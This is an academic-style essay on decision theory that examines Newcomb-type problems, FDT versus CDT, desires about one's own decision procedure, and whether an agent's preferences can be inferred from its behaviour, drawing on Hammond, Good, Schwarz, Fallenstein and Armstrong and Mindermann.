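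The essay's main claim is that a choice on one dimension limits the choices on the others, and it cites several theorems to show this. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must rank her options by expected utility if her preferences are continuous and she treats the same remaining choices the same way wherever they occur in a larger problem. The broker's client violates the second condition, because she picks the risky share when she faces the choice alone but plans to pick the safe one when the choice is part of a larger problem.

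I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who averages and conditionalises can never expect to lose by looking at free information, as long as looking doesn't affect what she stands to gain and she can still choose any of her original acts afterwards. Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that this can fail for someone who violates the independence axiom and hasn't bound herself to a plan. If the broker's client learned that the choice had come up, she would cancel her instructions and buy the risky share. Her prospects before learning anything would then be worth 0.9901 instead of 1, so she would give up as much as 0.0099 units to keep the broker from telling her. An EDT agent pays for a blindfold in the transparent boxes problem for a similar reason, even though she averages.

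Such a person is easy to exploit if she does whatever she prefers at each moment. Briggs (2015), in a review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, explains that a bookmaker can charge her for switching between options and leave her worse off whatever happens. Buchak answers that she should either foresee her later choices or make a plan and keep to it. If she keeps to her plan, the bookmaker can't exploit her. But the investor must then buy the safe share while preferring the risky one, much as the hitchhiker must hand over money she would now rather keep.

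A defender of FDT can hardly object to that, but she will find it harder to use Hammond's theorem to show that everyone should judge gambles by their expected utility. An agent who follows FDT takes $1,001,000 over $1,000,000 in an ordinary choice, but takes the $1,000,000 when a predictor has filled two transparent boxes. The defender can say that the predictor makes it a different problem, but the cautious investor likewise says that a choice is a different problem when it began as part of a larger gamble.

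## Wanting to decide in a particular way

The cautious investor cares about the risks in a gamble, but not about how she chooses between gambles. Someone else may want to reason clearly, trust her instincts or treat everyone fairly when she decides, even if another way of deciding would get her more of everything else she wants. The success claim covers whatever an agent wants, so it should cover these desires too. But they make the claim harder to apply, because the agent's decision procedure is then part of what she wants as well as a means of getting it.

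### What causal reasoning is worth

Suppose an agent wants money but also values acting on causal reasoning for its own sake, as much as she would value an extra *v* dollars. She can choose her procedure before the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies her, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The two procedures are worth

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxing, by causal reasoning: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 + *v* = $11,000 + *v*

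The second is better for her if *v* is more than $979,000. If the predictor were right only 70 per cent of the time, *v* would need to be more than $399,000.

So an agent who wants only money should choose the one-boxing procedure, and an agent who cares enough about causal reasoning should choose the two-boxing procedure, even though they face the same predictor and have the same beliefs. Both are following the success claim. The last premise of the argument for one-boxing fails, because the one-boxing procedure doesn't best serve every agent's ends.

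Hardly anyone would give up $979,000 for a way of thinking, but she may value causal reasoning in every decision, and most decisions don't involve a predictor. If one decision in a thousand is a Newcomb problem, causal reasoning costs her an average of $979 per decision, so she should keep it if she values it at more than that each time. If she valued it that much but followed FDT, she would have a reason to switch to CDT. This is an exception to Demski's claim that agents who follow FDT would keep following it.

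Whether she can decide the way she wants and still get the money also depends on exactly what she wants. If she is content for causal reasoning to select her procedure, she can have both, because causal reasoning favours becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made. She has to choose between them only if she wants causal reasoning to select each act.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky argued that people can look for whichever procedure wins, without attachment to any particular "ritual of cognition", because the predictor cares only about what they will choose. But people can themselves care about how they decide. Yudkowsky would suspect that this desire is an excuse. He compares changing one's idea of winning to suit a theory with deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that Newcomb's problem stops making the theory look bad. This is a fair complaint about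 someone who first claims to value causal reasoning after finding the closed box empty. But he also treats desires as fixed, so he can't ask someone who has always wanted to reason causally to give up that desire.

### The desire not to maximise expected utility

The agent who loves causal reasoning at least gets clear advice, unlike the agent Schwarz describes in the blog post *A desire that thwarts decision theory* (2019). This second agent wants *not* to maximise expected utility, where her utilities reflect all her desires, including this one.

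Suppose first that she wants nothing else. If only some of her options maximised expected utility, those would be the ones with the feature she dislikes, so the others would be better, which is a contradiction. All her options must therefore be equally good. She then maximises expected utility whatever she does, and her desire can never come true. (Schwarz puts this cautiously, since he thinks the full argument isn't trivial.)

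Suppose she also likes apples, though less than she dislikes maximising expected utility, and has to choose between an apple and a banana. The apple is worth 1 unit to her, the banana 0, and maximising expected utility −2. There are three possibilities.

| Which option maximises expected utility? | Apple | Banana | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the apple | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | Banana |
| Only the banana | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Apple |
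| Both | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | Apple |

The assumption in each row leads to a contradiction. If only one of the fruits maximises expected utility, the other is better because it lacks the bad feature. If they tie, both have the bad feature, but the agent still prefers the apple, so they don't tie. Schwarz concludes that at least one of the options seems to have no well-defined expected utility.

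He assumes that her desire not to maximise is stronger than her desire for an apple, that the two desires are fully separable (the apple adds the same amount whether or not she maximises), and that she is certain what she wants. He thinks all three assumptions could be weaker. With a weaker desire not to maximise, she would face the contradiction in fewer choices, but she would still face it in some. If the apple were worth 3 units, it would still be worth 1 after the penalty, so she could take it without contradiction. But she would face the contradiction again if she had to choose between the apple and a pear worth 2, because the difference between them is smaller than the penalty.

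The opposite desire, to be someone who does maximise expected utility, also causes a problem. Suppose maximising adds 2 units of value. If only choosing the apple maximises, the apple is worth 3 and the banana 0. If only choosing the banana maximises, the banana is worth 2 and the apple 1. Both cases are consistent, so although she would rather have an apple, nothing in the theory rules out the answer that she should take the banana.

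Schwarz's argument has the same form as Lewis's argument about a predictor who rewards only the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. Lewis could conclude that nobody can run such a game with people who know the rules. It is harder to conclude that nobody can have Schwarz's desire, because a rebellious person who has read some decision theory might well have it. The independence claim is supposed to apply to her too.

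A defender of the claim might suggest she really wants something slightly different. Perhaps she only dislikes *calculating* expected utilities. She can then take the apple out of habit, like the tennis player who doesn't stop to estimate likelihoods, and she won't mind that her choice maximises expected utility. Or perhaps she only wants to avoid whichever fruit she likes best. She then takes the banana, which is worth 0 to her, while the apple is worth −1. Both desires are consistent, but with either one she maximises expected utility, which is what Schwarz's agent wanted to avoid.

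### Fair coins and other people's algorithms

Most desires about how to decide don't refer to decision theory. Fallenstein (2012) discusses an example in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post defending the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A parent has an old car to give to one of two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than pick one. The independence axiom rules out this preference, because it implies that if two outcomes are equally good, an even chance of each is just as good as either.

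Fallenstein replies that "my younger child got the car because of a coin toss" and "my younger child got the car because I chose her" are different outcomes. If fairness adds value to an outcome, the outcome with the coin toss is better and the axiom still holds. One commenter points out that nobody tosses a coin to choose between two equally good shells on a beach. The parent tosses one for the children's sake, to show that neither is the favourite.

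Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued more generally that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses, and that a theory of maximising can accommodate this if it gives up some of the regularities that standard models assume. Sen's account covers the parent but not Schwarz's agent, because no description of the agent's outcomes makes her options comparable.

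Fallenstein also considers Alice, a manager who has settled on a bonus for Bob, a member of her team. She then hears of a project he would love but can't spare him for it, so she raises his bonus to compensate. Like Maurice, she cares about an option she turned down. Fallenstein doubts that people would want to keep such preferences after thinking about them, but warns against ruling them out as irrational. Someone could reasonably object to the algorithm their AI uses even if the AI works, for instance if it had planned their whole life in advance or ran conscious simulations of people to make its plans.

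A commenter thought it was obviously sensible to care about an AI's algorithm. Fallenstein answered that people usually care about the algorithm as a means. He added that a theorist might be tempted to forbid caring about it as an end, because that could make it easier to prove theorems about AIs that modify themselves. The post's two examples are reasons not to forbid it.

Fallenstein's one condition is that people state their wishes as properties of the world, without referring to whichever agent is acting. Suppose two AIs have the same preferences. Above all, neither wants anyone to blow up the Earth. Beyond that, each wants as many paperclips as possible if it *could* have blown up the Earth, and as many staples as possible if it couldn't. If only one controls nuclear weapons, they will pursue different ends despite having the same preferences. So a person who doesn't want an AI to plan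 her life should want *all* AIs to refrain, and Alice should want Bob to get a larger bonus whenever the company could have moved him and decided not to.

This condition seems reasonable for instructions to a machine, but less so for the desires of people, who often want things for themselves in particular. Either way, it doesn't exclude the agent who values causal reasoning, because she can want a certain named person, who happens to be her, to reason causally. How that person reasons is as much a property of the world as the result of a coin toss.

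### Why does the hitchhiker pay?

If desires can concern how one acts as well as what one gets, we can explain a person's behaviour in more than one way. SilasBarta (2010), in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, compares two explanations of a hitchhiker who pays for his rescue:

- He wants his rescuer to have the money, and this outweighs his desire to keep it.
- He cares only about himself, but he uses a procedure on which he pays, because people with other procedures die in the desert.

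SilasBarta calls the explanations "observationally equivalent" and prefers the second, because the first adds a desire that the hitchhiker may not have. He applies the same reasoning to parents who make sacrifices for their children. Natural selection plays the part of the driver, since genes that don't lead parents to care for their young tend to disappear. Parents might therefore want only their own good but use a decision procedure that has survived selection.

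The first commenter, Perplexed, preferred to leave the decision procedure alone and let natural selection shape people's desires and body language. On this account, the hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver sees that he probably means it. The hitchhiker later pays because he would hate breaking a promise more than losing the money, so standard decision theory explains what both of them do.

Schwarz similarly writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would have it follow CDT and care about others. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, both go to prison for five years if both confess and for one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose one twin cares as much about the other's years in prison as about her own. If the other stays silent, they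 serve two years in total if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, they serve ten years whatever she does. So even under CDT she has a reason to stay silent. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will likewise refuse to pay a blackmailer. The agent Schwarz would design would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

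An agent might even choose such a desire. Pruss (2015) treats making a commitment as lowering one's own utility for certain scenarios, as if by building robots that would punish one for ending up in them. Lowering it equally for every scenario would be stupid, since the agent would behave as before and be worse off. But it could be sensible to lower it for scenarios in which he gives in to blackmailers who can predict his choice and would leave him alone if they expected him to refuse. If paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000, he has to lower his utility for giving in by the equivalent of more than $999,000 before CDT favours refusing.

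Schwarz's and Pruss's proposals weaken the case for FDT. A selfish hitchhiker does far better on average if he follows FDT than if he follows CDT. But if keeping his promise is worth more than $1,000 to him, he pays on either theory and does equally well on both. So the advantage of FDT here depends on what he wants.

However, the two explanations aren't fully equivalent, as we can see by changing the story. Suppose one hitchhiker follows FDT and cares only about his life and his money, while another follows CDT and minds breaking a promise as much as losing $5,000. For each of them, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Both have reached the city.

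| | Follows FDT, selfish | Follows CDT, hates breaking promises |
|---|---|---|
| He promised $1,000, and the driver is 99% accurate | Pays | Pays |
| Same, but the driver never asked for a promise | Pays | Keeps the money |
| Same as the first, but he promised $50,000 | Pays | Keeps the money |
| Same as the first, but the driver picks people up at random | Keeps the money | Pays |

The second row matters most, because in SilasBarta's version the hitchhiker and his rescuer never communicate. Perplexed's explanation doesn't apply to that version unless the hitchhiker has some further desire, such as to show gratitude. In the last row, being someone who pays makes no difference to whether he is rescued, so FDT favours keeping the money, but someone who wants to keep his promises would still pay. People who would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes behave more like the promise-keeper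 than like a follower of FDT.

These tests work only because we specified what each hitchhiker wants. If we may attribute any desires to them, we can always find some that fit their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows a person's *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and wants to divide it into a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which takes any reward function and returns a policy.

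They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long, because the planner can ignore the rewards and return the observed policy every time. So however much the observer sees, the person might want anything. For our promise-keeper, these are some of the possibilities:

- He wants to live, to keep his money and to keep his word, and he is good at getting what he wants.
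- He wants nothing at all and does all this by reflex.
- He wants only to do, in each situation, exactly what he does.
- He wants to die poor with his promises broken, and he always chooses what he wants least.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out the last three possibilities as contrived by appealing to simplicity, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The second and third need little more than a description of his behaviour, which any explanation must also generate, so they are among the simplest. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the desires and the way he pursues them. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one any description could have the shortest program.

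This undermines SilasBarta's argument that the explanation with fewer desires is better, but it doesn't support Perplexed's explanation either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's desires or planning that can't be learned from observing behaviour. They note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

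If we asked the hitchhiker why he paid, he would probably say that keeping the money felt wrong. SilasBarta suggests that moral feelings may be what following such a procedure feels like from the inside. But if the feeling disappears when the hitchhiker made no promise, and persists when the driver was choosing at random, it is better evidence that he dislikes breaking promises than that he follows FDT.

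### Leaving the procedure out of the outcome

The natural fix is to limit the success claim to desires about outcomes, and to describe outcomes without mentioning how the agent made her decision. We need the second restriction because Fallenstein counts anything an agent cares about as part of the outcome, including a coin toss. The limited claim leaves out any value the agent places on causal reasoning, and it doesn't apply to Schwarz's agent.

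Such a limit is reasonable because, to compare two tools, we need a measure of success that doesn't mention either of them. If we want to know which of two roads gets a traveller home sooner, it doesn't matter that she finds one prettier. The limit also doesn't rank desires, since it doesn't imply that anyone is irrational to care about how she decides.

But if the traveller cares about the view, then the view matters to which road she *should* take. The success claim is similarly about which procedure an agent should use. The limited version can still identify the procedure that gets an agent the most money, but it gives her no reason to use that procedure if she cares more about something it leaves out. It also leaves out the parent's wish to be fair, which is a very reasonable desire. The limited version therefore restricts the content of desires, even if the restriction comes from the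 purpose of the comparison and not from a view about what is worth wanting.

The limit doesn't even guarantee that the best procedure takes one box. The two-boxer who hates leaving money behind doesn't care how she reasons, and would be just as happy to take both boxes on a coin flip. If she hates leaving the thousand dollars enough, two-boxing still serves her better. To exclude her, we would have to count only what the agent gets out of the boxes. The argument would then hold for any use the agent has for the prize, which is a much narrower claim than that it holds for any desires.

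A narrower limit would exclude only desires about whether one's choice maximises expected utility. This would exclude the desire of Schwarz's agent but allow the parent's. It would also allow the desire of the agent who values causal reasoning, but that desire isn't a problem for the success claim, because we could work out which procedure was best for her. Some Humeans might try to avoid even this limit by treating Schwarz's case as a conflict between desires, which they already allow theorists to criticise. But wanting an apple doesn't conflict with wanting not to maximise expected utility in the way that Maurice's preferences seem to conflict with one another. The contradiction appears only when we use the theory to evaluate the options, so excluding these desires is an exception to the independence claim, though a small one.

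Yudkowsky and Soares's limit to fair problems is more like the broader restriction than it first appears. Suppose that a sponsor pays *v* dollars to anyone who decides by causal reasoning. The two-boxing procedure is again worth $11,000 + *v*, so it does better if *v* is more than $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this problem unfair, because the payment depends on how the agent decides and not only on what she does. The agent who values causal reasoning for its own sake faces the same figures, except that the reward comes from her own desire instead of from a sponsor.

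A defender of FDT can reasonably set the sponsor aside, since a procedure isn't bad just because somebody pays people not to use it. An agent who loses money to a biased sponsor can blame bad luck and still hold that her procedure was the best one for what she wanted. An agent's own desire to reason causally is harder to set aside, because a procedure that doesn't let her reason that way fails by the success claim's own standard.
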